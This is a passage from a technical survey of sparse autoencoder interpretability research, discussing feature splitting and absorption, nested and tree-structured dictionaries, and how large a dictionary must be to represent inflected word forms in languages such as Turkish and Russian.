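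The past-tense result is more informative. Jing and colleagues found a feature that fired on all 80 test sentences in the past tense and on none of the 80 sentences for each of four other suffixes, *-er*, *-ing*, *-less* and *-ness*. Assuming the 80 past-tense sentences used many different verbs, this feature responds to the past tense in general rather than to individual forms such as *walked*.

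The evidence that the model uses past-tense features is weak. Jing and colleagues raised such features in layer 8 to a fixed high value, and GPT-4o judged the past tense more prominent in 12% of the resulting texts, compared with 4% for random features. The example text they print is barely coherent. Setting the features to zero made the past tense less prominent in 48% of cases, compared with 44% for random features. Jing and colleagues suggest that other features for the same phenomenon make up for the missing ones, which would be a kind of splitting, but they don't report whether those features divide the past tense by verb, context or something else.

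The selection method favours shared features even more strongly than the one used for plurals. A feature for *walked* alone would fire in perhaps one of the 50 pairs and score close to zero. *LinguaLens* can therefore show that a general feature exists, but it cannot count the narrow ones. Its dataset lists regular and irregular past forms separately, so testing the same feature on both would show whether it covers both *walked* and *went*, and therefore whether it represents the tense or just the ending *-ed*.

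### Features that seem specific to one form

The best-known way to find out what a single feature responds to is to have a language model describe it. Many such descriptions are based only on the texts that activate the feature most strongly. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 also tests its explanations. It proposes several for each feature, writes sentences that should activate the feature if an explanation is right, and revises the explanation based on the results.

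One of their examples is a feature in layer 23 of Qwen3-4b. According to a standard automatic description, it detected English negative contractions with *n't*. In the new tests, it fired on the *'t* that follows *can* but not on *won't* or *don't*, so it represents a particular combination of word and ending. Dooms and Wilhelm found that many features mainly reconstruct common pairs of tokens, so we would expect features like this one whether or not dictionaries split grammatical concepts.

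A feature in layer 3 of the same model looks even more form-specific, but it probably responds to tokens or sequences of letters. According to its description, it fires on *hamstring* but not on plurals, and on *amnesty* but not on derived forms. It also fires on *Darmstadt* and *Armstrong*. These words have similar spellings but no meaning in common. If the tokeniser cuts *hamstrings* differently from *hamstring*, the feature could miss the plural for reasons unrelated to number.

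Some features instead respond to several related words. Han and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma-2-2b that fires on both *sudden* and *suddenly*. A feature in Qwen3-4b fires on *Recreational* and on *Recreativo*, a related word in Spanish and Portuguese. Both cases involve derivation, so they are evidence about related lexemes and not directly about the forms of one lexeme.

A description that has survived testing can establish that a feature fires on one form of a word and not on another. It cannot show how common such features are, and Han and colleagues sampled only ten features per layer, in four layers of each model. It also cannot show that the dictionary splits the lexeme. To show that for *hamstring*, we would need to know which features fire on *hamstrings* and whether any feature fires on both forms.

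The descriptions are also often inaccurate. In one test, a language model wrote new sentences from the description alone, and a sentence succeeded if it activated the feature to at least half of its highest observed strength. The success rate was 54% for the ten features from layer 3 of Qwen3-4b and only 28% for those from layer 23.

Descriptions of features in richly inflected languages need the same caution. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) includes a feature whose description mentions Russian case endings, diminutives and verb aspect. Its listed tokens include *Александ* and *ров*, which form the surname Aleksandrov, and the single letter *Г*. Others, such as *на* and *я*, could be endings. On this evidence, the feature responds to fragments of Russian words, and the grammatical description is too specific.

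### Counting splits in a paradigm

Chanin and colleagues test for splitting with *k*-sparse probes, which are linear probes limited to *k* features, so the test does not rely on descriptions. They train a probe on the whole dictionary with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, and keep the *k* features with the largest weights. Then they train an ordinary probe on those *k* features alone. They increase *k* from 1 to 15, and count a split when adding one feature raises F1 by more than 0.03.

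They tested this on the first letters of tokens in Gemma-2-2B. In a layer 0 dictionary with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 105, F1 for "starts with L" rose sharply when they used two features, the lower-case and upper-case ones mentioned earlier, instead of one. For the letter N, adding a second feature hardly changed F1. Across many dictionaries for the same model, splits were more frequent when L0 was lower, which fits the earlier argument that sparsity pressure favours narrow features.

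Upper-case and lower-case L resemble two forms of one lexeme, so a researcher could run the same test on *ev* ("house"). They would collect sentences that cover all the forms of *ev*, along with sentences containing other nouns, read the activations on each noun's last token, and train probes to recognise "house". If the dictionary has a general house feature, a probe should need only that feature to recognise every form.

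Suppose instead that the lexeme has *n* equally common forms, each with its own feature that fires on nothing else. A probe with *k* of these features finds a share *k*/*n* of the cases and makes no false alarms, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2k}{n+k}$$

For an English noun with two forms, the second feature raises F1 from 0.67 to 1, which is clearly a split. For a noun with six forms, it raises F1 from 0.29 to 0.50. For a Turkish noun with 84 forms, it raises F1 only from 0.024 to 0.047. This increase is below the 0.03 threshold, so the test would miss the split even though this dictionary splits the lexeme most completely. The test starts to miss such splits at 64 forms. In real text some forms are much more common than others, and the test would probably detect splits among the common forms and miss the rest.

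The coverage measure from the study of parts of speech avoids this problem, because it asks how many features a category needs in total. The researcher could apply it to the forms of one noun, and also to one grammatical value across many nouns, such as the locative case ("in"). For the three Turkish dictionaries in the earlier calculation, with all forms equally common, it would give these results:

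| Dictionary | Features for 95% of one noun's forms | Features for 95% of the locative forms of 1,000 nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 1 | 1 |
| One per noun and one per combination of endings | 1 | 14 |
| One per form | 80 | 13,300 |

Both columns are necessary because a test on the noun alone would give the same result for the first two dictionaries and fail to detect features for bundles of endings.

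A feature that fires on every word would cover every form, so the test should admit only features that rarely fire on other nouns (or, for the locative, on other cases). A count above 1 could also have causes other than splitting by word form. The features might divide *ev* by topic, with one for buildings and another for family homes, or a general feature might miss a few forms because of absorption, which the next section covers. Checking which forms each feature fires on would distinguish these explanations. The researcher could also choose the features using half of the forms and measure coverage on the other half. A general house feature would still fire on the second half, but features for single forms would not.

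## Do general features miss words that have a feature of their own?

A dictionary's shared "plural" feature can miss some plurals. It might fire on *lamps* and *songs* but not on *children*, because a separate feature for *children* supplies the plural direction. Chanin and colleagues found this effect, called absorption, in every language-model dictionary they tested. But they tested for it using the first letters of words, and nobody has published a test on inflection.

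### The feature that missed "short"

First letters suit such a test because a word's spelling alone determines the right answer. Chanin and colleagues showed Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters, then a new word such as *dog*, for which the model had to give the letter *D*. Every word was a single token. They trained probes to predict the first letter from the model's activations on the word, and compared the probes with features from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs from Google DeepMind. The dictionaries had about 16,000 and 65,000 features.

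For each letter, they picked the feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. No dictionary did as well as the probes. In dictionaries with a low L0, the letter features gave few false alarms but missed many words, and in those with a high L0 it was the other way round.

In a layer 3 dictionary with an L0 of 59, feature 6510 detects words beginning with S (F1 of 0.81). It did not fire on *short*, although the probe recognised the S and the model could spell the word. Feature 1085, which responds to *short*, *SHORT* and similar variants, fired instead.

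Feature 1085 points only slightly in the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine similarity with the probe is 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fired on *short* about five times as strongly as feature 6510 fires on other words, so it added roughly as much of the S direction as feature 6510 adds on those words.

Two ablations tested whether the model used that contribution. Chanin and colleagues measured the model's confidence in the right letter *y* as

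$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l$$

where *g* is the score the model gives to each capital letter as the next token. Ablating feature 1085 lowered *m* by more than 6, and no other feature had an effect above 0.5. They then removed the part of feature 1085's direction that lies along the probe and repeated the ablation. This time it had no significant effect. The model's knowledge that *short* starts with S therefore depended on the S component of feature 1085, not on the rest of it.

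Gaps like this matter to anyone who edits a model through its features. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model named by switching off the old letter's feature and switching on another's. With the best dictionaries, in layers 7 to 9, this often worked, but the edit took full effect on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce this difference, though they do not attribute it to absorption. Similarly, switching off a "plural" feature could make *lamps* singular but leave *children* unchanged.

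### How often does it happen?

To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues first find the letter's main features, using the *k*-sparse test for splitting so that separate features for capital and lower-case letters both count. They then collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main features are silent (a sample of 200 if there are more). For each word, they estimate the effect of ablating every active feature. A word counts as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025 and leads the next feature by at least 1.0 on the scale of *m*. The measure is

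$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed words}}{\text{number of words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

The absorption rate rose with SAE width and fell with L0, but showed no clear pattern across layers. Absorption also occurred in SAEs that Chanin and colleagues trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, so it is not unique to Gemma Scope.

These rates are probably too low. The measure leaves out cases where two features together replace the main feature, and cases where the main feature fires weakly instead of not at all. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has by then copied the letter to the position where the model writes its answer, so ablating features on the original word changes nothing.

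A variant without ablation works at every layer. It asks what share of the probe direction in the activation comes from a given feature. If **d** is the probe direction, **a** the activation and **â**<sub>*l*</sub> the contribution of feature *l*, the feature counts as absorbing when

$$\frac{\hat{\mathbf{a}}_l \cdot \mathbf{d}}{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{d}} > \tau$$

for some threshold τ. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, adopts this approach and extends it to partial absorption and to several absorbing features. The price is that a large share of the direction does not prove that the model uses it.

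*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* applied a measure of this kind, with a threshold of 40%, to 36 dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. TopK dictionaries with about 65,000 features had an average rate of 22% to 32% at an L0 of 20 to 40. The average rate was at most 2.4% in every TopK dictionary with an L0 of 160 or more. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty never exceeded 7.8%, but the sparsest of them lacked good letter features. Their main features fired on as little as 9% of a letter's tokens, and no other feature took over on the rest.

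The same study shows the downside of a higher L0. In the table, a feature counts as narrower if at least half of its tokens start with the letter, and precision is the share of the main feature's tokens that start with the letter.

| TopK dictionary | 4,000 features, L0 40 | 65,000 features, L0 40 | 65,000 features, L0 160 | 65,000 features, L0 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of the letter on which only a narrower feature fires | 2% | 35% | 4% | 0% |
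| How often the main feature fires when a narrower one does | 65% | 41% | 91% | 99% |
| Precision of the main feature | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Raising L0 to 640 eliminates the misses caused by absorption, but it causes so many false alarms that the main feature is nearly useless as a detector. On average, the feature fires on at least half the tokens of nine different letters.

The study also examined why the main feature does not fire on some tokens. At an L0 of 20, its encoder gave a positive score on 85% to 96% of the tokens where only a narrower feature fired, compared with 2% to 12% for a random feature. The encoder had detected the letter, but other features scored higher and took the available places. In dictionaries with an L0 of 80 or more, the main feature typically ranked between 500th and 2,900th when it did not fire, so letting a few more features fire would not have activated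 it.

### Absorption without nesting

In the toy experiment described earlier, the absorbed concept always contained the absorbing one. *A Geometric View* found that most absorbing features only partly overlap with the letter. "House" and "plural" overlap in the same way, so absorption may affect inflection too.

In one of its dictionaries, the main feature for S missed 682 test tokens. Other features absorbed 486 of these, with one feature absorbing 306. That feature responds to the letters *st* anywhere in a token, as in *isStatic* and *RestController*, and only 56% of its tokens start with S. Other absorbing features respond to a word and its translations, such as *love*, *Liebe*, *aime* and *amor*.

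In the study, none of the 7,067 absorbing features fires mostly where the main feature of its letter fires. This follows partly from the definition, since an absorbing feature is one that fires where the main feature does not. In the dictionaries with the most absorption, about half of the absorbing features' tokens do not start with the letter. This is better evidence that the letter and the absorbing concept overlap without either containing the other, as "plural" and "house" do.

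Absorbing features may still take over grammatical values less often than first letters, because the forms of a lexeme usually share their first letter but differ in number, case or tense. Chanin and colleagues describe absorbing features as roughly tied to one token and its variants, and give the example of a feature that covers *Snake*, *SNAKE* and *snakes*. This feature could supply "starts with S" for all three, but not "plural", because it would then add the plural direction to *Snake* as well. *A Geometric View* mentions a feature for the forms of *add* and their translations, which could likewise absorb a first letter but not a tense.

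The "plural" feature is therefore at risk of missing words mainly when they have a feature of their own that fires mostly on plurals. Some of these features would be specific to one form, such as *children*. Others could cover a whole lexeme that is rarely singular, such as *parent*. In the toy experiment where the specific concept sometimes occurred without the general one, the general feature fired more weakly but did not turn off. The same might happen to "plural" on *parents*.

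A lexeme's general feature may fail to activate on forms of the word that have their own features. Turkish *evde* literally means "in the house" but is also the ordinary way to say "at home", so it is frequent and has a use of its own. A dictionary could well contain a separate feature for *evde* and a general feature for *ev* ("house") that does not activate on it. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate the general feature most strongly would have no reason to notice the gap.

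### Testing plurals instead of first letters

Researchers could adapt the first-letter test to inflection by using a treebank's labels for lexemes and grammatical values. Parts of this proposal have precedents. Dalili and Mahdavi extended the test to families of concepts, so it need not depend on spelling. Bondielli and colleagues used treebank labels to count the tokens on which no feature from a part of speech's group fired. They did not check whether another feature supplied the missing direction, so their counts do not distinguish absorption from ordinary misses.

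| Step | First letters | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the label | Spelling of the token | Treebank label of the word in its sentence |
| Where to read the activation | The word's only token | The word's last token |
| Words for testing the probe | Tokens left out of training | Nouns left out of training in all their forms |
| Behaviour to measure after ablation | Choice of letter | Choice between *is* and *are* |
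| How to count | Each token once | Each form once, and each occurrence once |

Leaving whole nouns out of the training data prevents the probe from memorising which forms are plural. For a lexeme such as *ev*, the researcher would instead train the probe on some of its forms and test it on the others. The main features would again be all those that together detect the property, because a plural feature that activates only on words for people has not been absorbed when it does not activate on *lamps*.

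Misses need to be counted both by distinct form and by occurrence in running text, because the most frequent forms are also the most likely to have their own feature. Suppose a language has 10,000 plural forms whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the second most common occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. If the "plural" feature doesn't activate on the 100 most common forms, it misses 1% of the forms but 53% of the plurals in running text. First-letter studies count each token in a list once, so they would not show this difference.

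Agreement is a good causal test for number in English. A researcher could ablate a *children* feature and check whether the model then prefers singular verbs, as it did when Solinsky and Pakhomov changed its general plural features. The researcher should run the ablation rather than estimate its effect from gradients, because Solinsky and Pakhomov found that such estimates predicted the effect of full-sized changes less well than they expected. Chanin and colleagues used a related estimate. Pythia-70m also had more features marking plural nouns than features that affected its verbs, so the variant without ablation could count some absorbing features that agreement does not depend on.

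Case is harder to test this way. No later word in a Turkish sentence has to agree with a noun's case, so there is no equivalent of *is* and *are*. The variant without ablation would still work, and it may even work without the probe. Across the TopK dictionaries in *A Geometric View*, the probe-based rate correlated at 0.975 with the share of a letter's tokens on which a narrower feature fired and no main feature did.

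Syncretism is the next obstacle. Russian *doma* can mean "of the house" or, with the stress on the other syllable, "houses", and ordinary spelling does not mark stress. A "plural" feature should fire on it only when it means "houses". English has a similar problem with *houses*, which can also be a verb, as in "The city houses ten thousand people". Solinsky and Pakhomov avoided this by choosing only words that were nouns, or verbs, in more than 75% of their uses. In a left-to-right model, the words that make the meaning clear may come after *doma*, too late to affect its activation. The test should therefore keep the requirement that the probe classifies the word correctly, since otherwise the model may not yet have represented the plural.

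Endings that combine several values, like the *-am* of Russian *domam* ("to the houses"), make the result harder to interpret. If a "dative plural" feature fires on *domam* and supplies both directions, the test would count two absorptions, one for "dative" and one for "plural". But this feature could fire on every noun with the ending, unlike a feature for *domam* alone. The researcher would need to sort absorbing features by whether they fire on one form, on one combination of endings across many nouns, or on most forms of one noun. If most datives in the training text are singular, a "dative" probe may also partly detect singular nouns, so the probe's examples should include equal numbers of singular and plural nouns.

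The last difficulty is words that span several tokens. The first-letter studies used only single tokens, and Solinsky and Pakhomov found 1,700 English nouns whose singular and plural are both single tokens in Pythia's vocabulary. In Turkish, the same restriction would leave mostly frequent forms, which are the most likely to have their own feature. Absorption would then look more common in Turkish because of how the researcher chose the words. Including multi-token words avoids this but complicates the ablation. If the tokenizer splits a word into *saat* + *lerde*, a later token can draw on both pieces, so ablating a feature on the second piece may not remove all the information.

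Comparisons between languages would also have to separate absorption from weak representation. In *A Geometric View*, the main features for B and M missed many Indonesian verbs with the prefixes *ber-* and *meN-*. Even among the verbs that the probe classified correctly, other features had absorbed only 1 of 84 *ber-* verbs and 6 of 243 *meN-* verbs. The study attributes the misses to the model's weak representation of the verbs' first letters. A Turkish "plural" feature could miss many plural words for the same reason, especially in a model that has seen little Turkish, so counting every miss as absorption would exaggerate how often absorption occurs.

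### Would nested dictionaries help?

The best-known remedy is the nested dictionary of Bussmann and colleagues, which they call a Matryoshka SAE. Apart from a small term that keeps features from falling out of use, its loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the nested groups of features:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

where *x̂*<sub>*m*</sub> is the reconstruction from the first *m* features. For Gemma-2-2B, the sizes in *M* were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. If an early feature for S were silent on *short*, the small groups would reconstruct *short* badly, even if a later feature supplied the S.

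Bussmann and colleagues give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature fired on female words such as *she*, *girl* and *Lily*. In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on *Lily*, which had its own feature. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 features also had features for *Lily* and *Sue*, but its feature for female names still fired on both.

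On the first-letter test with Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 5% for the Matryoshka dictionary and 49% for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. The Matryoshka dictionary needed an average of one feature per letter, while the BatchTopK dictionary needed three. The Matryoshka dictionary explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% compared with 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. *A Geometric View* reports absorption rates of only 22% to 32% for dictionaries similar to the BatchTopK one, so absolute rates depend heavily on how absorption is measured, and the tenfold difference within one study is more reliable.

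These tests involve general concepts that contain narrower ones, but the method could also work for a noun's number. Suppose "plural" is among the first 2,048 features and fires on *houses*. It supplies **p**, which leaves **h**, the same as for *house*. A separate feature for *houses* would then make the code no sparser, and one lexeme feature could serve both forms. The lexeme feature would not need to be in the smallest group, which has no room for thousands of nouns.

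The argument is weaker for Turkish. The smallest group has plenty of room to give each of the 84 combinations of endings counted earlier its own feature. A feature for "plural, my, in" could fire in place of three separate features, and the "plural" feature might not fire on any noun with those endings. The loss doesn't prevent this, because the nesting protects early features only from later ones, not from others in the same group. A Matryoshka dictionary might therefore keep lexemes whole in both languages but "plural" whole only in English.

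*Tree SAE* builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. It assigns each narrower feature one parent, and the feature can fire only when its parent does:

$$f^*_{\text{child}}(x) = \begin{cases} f_{\text{child}}(x) & \text{if } f^*_{\text{parent}}(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training periodically moves unused features to parents that need more of them. As in a Matryoshka dictionary, the upper levels must also reconstruct the activation without the lower ones. This encourages parent and child to have related meanings. Features can fire together without being related in meaning. In one case, a feature for expressions of time fired weakly whenever a feature for *Republican* and *Democrat* did.

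The experiments used layer 5 of GPT-2 Small and dictionaries of about 24,000 features. Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs, and both had much less than an ordinary TopK dictionary. Tree SAEs also reconstructed the activations better than either. However, more of their features never fire, which the study attributes to their rigid structure.

A tree fits inflection poorly because a feature for *houses* can have "house" or "plural" as its parent, but not both. Adding levels does not help, because the features above *houses* must form a single chain in which each fires only when the one above it does, and "house" and "plural" each occur without the other. If *houses* sits under "house", the rule guarantees that "house" fires on it, but "plural" might not. For *evlerimde* ("in my houses"), the rule would guarantee only one of the four general features. A dictionary that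 let a feature have several parents would fit better if it required all of them to fire whenever that feature did.

*C²R* (2026) traces splitting and absorption to the usual sparsity objective, which treats each input separately and so doesn't reward a dictionary for representing a concept consistently across inputs. It adds a training term that encourages this consistency, and reports much less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. The diagnosis would also apply to the forms of a noun, since *house* and *houses* are separate inputs that share a concept.

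Even a general feature that always fires may not be reliable. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) describes a "soft" form of absorption, in which both features fire but the general one weakens as the specific one strengthens. Matryoshka SAEs reduce the cases where the general feature doesn't fire at all, but they remain prone to soft absorption. A test on inflection should therefore also check whether the "plural" feature fires more weakly on common plurals than on rare ones with the same probe score. The study suggests that a less sparse dictionary with consistent features could be more useful than a sparser one with inconsistent features. This may be especially true of Turkish, whose nouns need more features at once.

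## How large a dictionary does a richly inflected language need?

The earlier figure of 84,000 form-specific features for 1,000 Turkish nouns holds only if every form gets its own feature. Most forms are probably too rare to get one. A noun with more forms could get more features, but its occurrences are divided among those forms, so each form is rarer on average. In Vania and Lopez's samples, the average distinct word occurred about 15 times in English and about 6 times in Finnish. Whether a form gets a feature depends on how common it is in the SAE's training text, how wide the dictionary is, and how strongly training favours sparsity.

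### How common must a form be?

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) measured the link between frequency and dictionary width in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The share of dead features, those that never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, was 2%, 35% and 65% respectively, so the largest dictionary had about 12 million live features.

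They then searched for features representing several hundred elements, cities, animals and foods with one-word names. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a feature if its frequency was slightly below one in *N*, where *N* is the number of live features. By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live features to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

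Nobody has tested the rule on inflected forms, but a rough calculation shows what it would imply. Suppose a noun accounts for one in 10,000 tokens, each of its forms is a single token, and the frequencies of its forms follow Zipf's law. The table counts the forms that are more common than one in *N* tokens.

| Live features | English forms above the threshold (of 2) | Turkish forms above the threshold (of 84) | Share of the Turkish noun's occurrences |
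|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 65,000 | 2 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 million | 2 | 19 | 71% |
| 12 million | 2 | 84 | 100% |

All the English forms pass at 30,000 live features, but the Turkish forms do not all pass until 4.2 million. The lexeme as a whole passes at 10,000 in both languages, and a value such as plural, which occurs with thousands of nouns, passes with far fewer. Frequency therefore favours shared features over form-specific ones, and more strongly in Turkish.

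For word forms, the threshold is probably a minimum. Templeton and colleagues point out that a dictionary can represent a concept that has no feature of its own by combining other features, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City. *Evlerimde* ("in my houses") is easy to build this way from "house", "plural", "my" and "in", whereas it's hard to see which features would combine to give a chemical element.

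### Rare forms compete with rare words

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of dividing *N* features among concepts. If concept *i* occurs with probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub> and gets *n*<sub>*i*</sub> features, the best dictionary minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

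where *L*<sub>*i*</sub> is the loss when the concept occurs. In the simplest case, a concept is either present or absent. The loss is 1 without a feature and λ with one, where λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. A second feature for the same concept gains nothing, so the best dictionary has one feature for each of the *N* most common concepts.

Inflected nouns complicate this, because a form-specific feature can lower the penalty even when the dictionary already has the general features. Suppose that a dictionary has one entry left. It could go to a form with frequency *p*, made of *k* directions that already have features, or to a rare noun with frequency *q* that has none. By the earlier calculation, the first choice saves *p*λ(*k* − √*k*). The second saves *q*(1 − λ). The form wins if

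$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda\,(k-\sqrt{k})}$$

With λ = 0.1, *houses* must be about 15 times as common as the rare noun to get the dictionary entry instead, while a Turkish form with four directions needs to be only 4.5 times as common. Raising λ to 0.3 strengthens the pressure for sparsity and lowers the ratios to about 4 and 1.2, so inflected forms displace rare words more easily.

A separate entry for a Turkish form saves more per occurrence than one for an English form, but the Turkish noun's occurrences are spread over 84 forms. If their frequencies follow Zipf's law, these effects almost cancel for the most common form, so its entry saves about as much in total as an entry for the most common English form. An entry for the tenth most common Turkish form saves a tenth as much. Even the most common form's entry may save nothing, because that form is probably the bare *ev*,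 which has nothing to merge if models leave default values unmarked.

Michaud and colleagues mainly study concepts that vary continuously. When they trained SAEs on points around a circle, adding features kept lowering the loss until the dictionary had dozens. In a simulation where only the most common concept behaved like this, a dictionary of 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts. Like the earlier bound for concepts with several dimensions, this result would apply to inflection only if a form's activations varied with context. The effect may also be uncommon in practice, since the loss stopped improving early when the toy activations varied in length as well as direction. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries waste features this way.

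The effect of width also depends on the number of active features. Peng and colleagues tracked a feature for inputs beginning with *a* across dictionaries of different widths. At a width of 512, it fired on 88% to 100% of the inputs beginning with each of *ab*, *ah*, *ap* and *as*. At 2,048, the corresponding feature still fired on all the *ah* inputs but on only 24% to 39% of the others, which now had features of their own. Recovery of the general concept improved again at larger widths.

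The small dictionaries allowed 32 active features per input and the largest allowed 128. When Peng and colleagues let the small ones use 128 as well, the dip disappeared. A lexeme feature could lose its forms and regain them in the same way, so if an experiment widened a Turkish dictionary without varying L0, the effect of a low L0 could look like an effect of width. A direct test would need activations on individual words, not whole texts.

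### How much training text?

An SAE can only learn a feature for a form that occurs in its training text. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, note that if samples were independent, a feature with probability *p* would be missing from *U* activations with probability

$$(1-p)^U$$

Training on the same activations again gives the SAE more practice with the features they contain, but cannot supply a missing one.

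Koriagin and colleagues tested how many different activations an SAE needs when the total amount of training stays fixed. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1 8B, English web text and dictionaries with 32 active features per token. With training fixed at 1.28 billion tokens, a dictionary of about 16,000 features came close to its best reconstruction with 20 to 40 million different activations. A dictionary of about 128,000 features needed 160 to 320 million, so the number needed roughly doubled each time the width doubled. The number also depended on the type of text. At one width, mathematical text required 80 million activations and Python code 40 million. They did not compare natural languages.

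Good reconstruction does not guarantee a stable set of features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with otherwise identical ones trained on 500 million. In Gemma-2-2B, reconstructions from the smaller runs preserved the model's predictions almost as well as those from the full run. But only 2% of the features from a 5-million-token run closely matched features in the full run, and only 29% did at 50 million tokens.

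These tests can easily miss rare word forms, which contribute little to average reconstruction. Suppose that 1% of the training text is Turkish, so that the noun from the earlier example accounts for one in a million tokens overall. A sample of 40 million tokens would contain the noun about 40 times but would have only a 9% chance of containing its rarest form. An SAE could reconstruct the sample well without having been trained on most of the noun's forms.

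More text would make these forms more likely to get a feature, but it would not necessarily make the general features more reliable. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than the reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Koriagin and colleagues found that absorption rose with the number of different activations at two of the three widths they tested. Both studies measured absorption using first letters.

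A rare form may not keep its feature even if it occurs in the training text. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) reports that the frequencies of features in existing SAEs closely follow a Zipf curve (R² = 0.982), but the rarest features fire less often than the curve predicts. Ayonrinde suggests that these features receive few updates during training, become less useful, and then fire even less until they die. Features for uncommon inflected forms would be among the most likely to die this way.

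### English or multilingual training text

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compares SAEs trained on English Wikipedia with SAEs trained on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in 21 languages, including Turkish, Polish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. The two sets have the same design and number of training steps, and cover several layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

The experiments test steering, which means changing a model's activations to change its output. To steer towards Turkish, the researchers took each feature's average strength on Turkish text and subtracted its average on the other languages. They added these differences to the feature strengths while the model translated an English sentence. The prompt asked for a translation into one language, and the steering was meant to make the model write in another.

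The table gives average scores over all language pairs, and higher scores are better. SpBLEU measures how much of the wording matches a reference translation, and COMET estimates how well the meaning matches.

| Model and layer | SAE training text | Output in the intended language | SpBLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 14 | English | 52% | 24.9 | 73.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 14 | 21 languages | 54% | 24.8 | 73.6 |
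| Gemma-2-9B, 23 | English | 22% | 18.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 23 | 21 languages | 24% | 19.7 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 13 | English | 62% | 12.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 13 | 21 languages | 58% | 16.1 | 66.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | English | 61% | 21.0 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | 21 languages | 57% | 22.5 | 73.3 |

The paper concludes that multilingual training consistently improves steering, but its results are mixed. In layer 14 of Gemma, where steering worked best, training the SAEs on multilingual rather than English text made almost no difference. In two layers of Llama, steering with the multilingual SAEs gave better translations, but steering with the English ones produced the intended language more often.

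The study also tested Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for the same Llama model, and could hardly steer with it. In layer 15, only 0.1% of the output was in the intended language. The paper suggests English-heavy training data and the design of the SAEs as likely causes. The training data cannot be the main cause, since the study's own English-only SAEs reached 61% in that layer.

These results concern language coverage and offer little evidence about inflection, because a pattern averaged over all the words in a language mostly reflects what distinguishes that language from others, rather than how the dictionary represents *ev* and *evler*. The method also adds the SAE's original reconstruction error back after steering, which preserves whatever the dictionary failed to represent. An SAE could therefore steer the model into Turkish while representing Turkish words badly. The paper reports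 neither reconstruction error nor L0 for the two sets, and it gives results for individual languages only as heatmaps.

The amount of training text is another reason for caution. The study selected 2.1 billion tokens for each set, but 30,000 training steps of 4,096 tokens come to only about 123 million. An equal split among 21 languages would give each under 6 million tokens, close to the smallest amount that Ghosh and colleagues tried. Rare forms would have had little chance of getting a feature. The trained SAEs are public, so researchers could compare how the English and multilingual dictionaries represent the forms of a Turkish noun.

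### One dictionary for 61 languages

Tiny Aya is a 3.35-billion-parameter model that Cohere Labs built for more than 70 languages, with one global version and three regional ones. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* trained an SAE with 16,384 features on layer 28 of each version, using a balanced mix of text in 61 languages. The SAEs explained about 95% of the variance in the activations. The paper then ran them on the same set of about 1,000 sentences in each language.

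In the global version, about 76% of the features were "universal", meaning that they fired broadly across writing systems, though not necessarily in every language. Another 6% were specific to one script, 1.4% to one language, and 16% were mixed. These shares depend on the thresholds that define the groups and on the number of features active per token (L0), which was about 140, compared with 64 in training. The extra weak activations may have made some features look more universal than they are.

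The number of active features per token varied greatly by language:

| Language | Active features per token |
|---|---|
| Irish | 645 |
| Welsh | 398 |
| Yoruba and Malagasy | 218 |
| Polish and Maltese | 215 |
| English | 143 |
| Hindi | 103 |
| Marathi | 101 |
| Gujarati | 90 |

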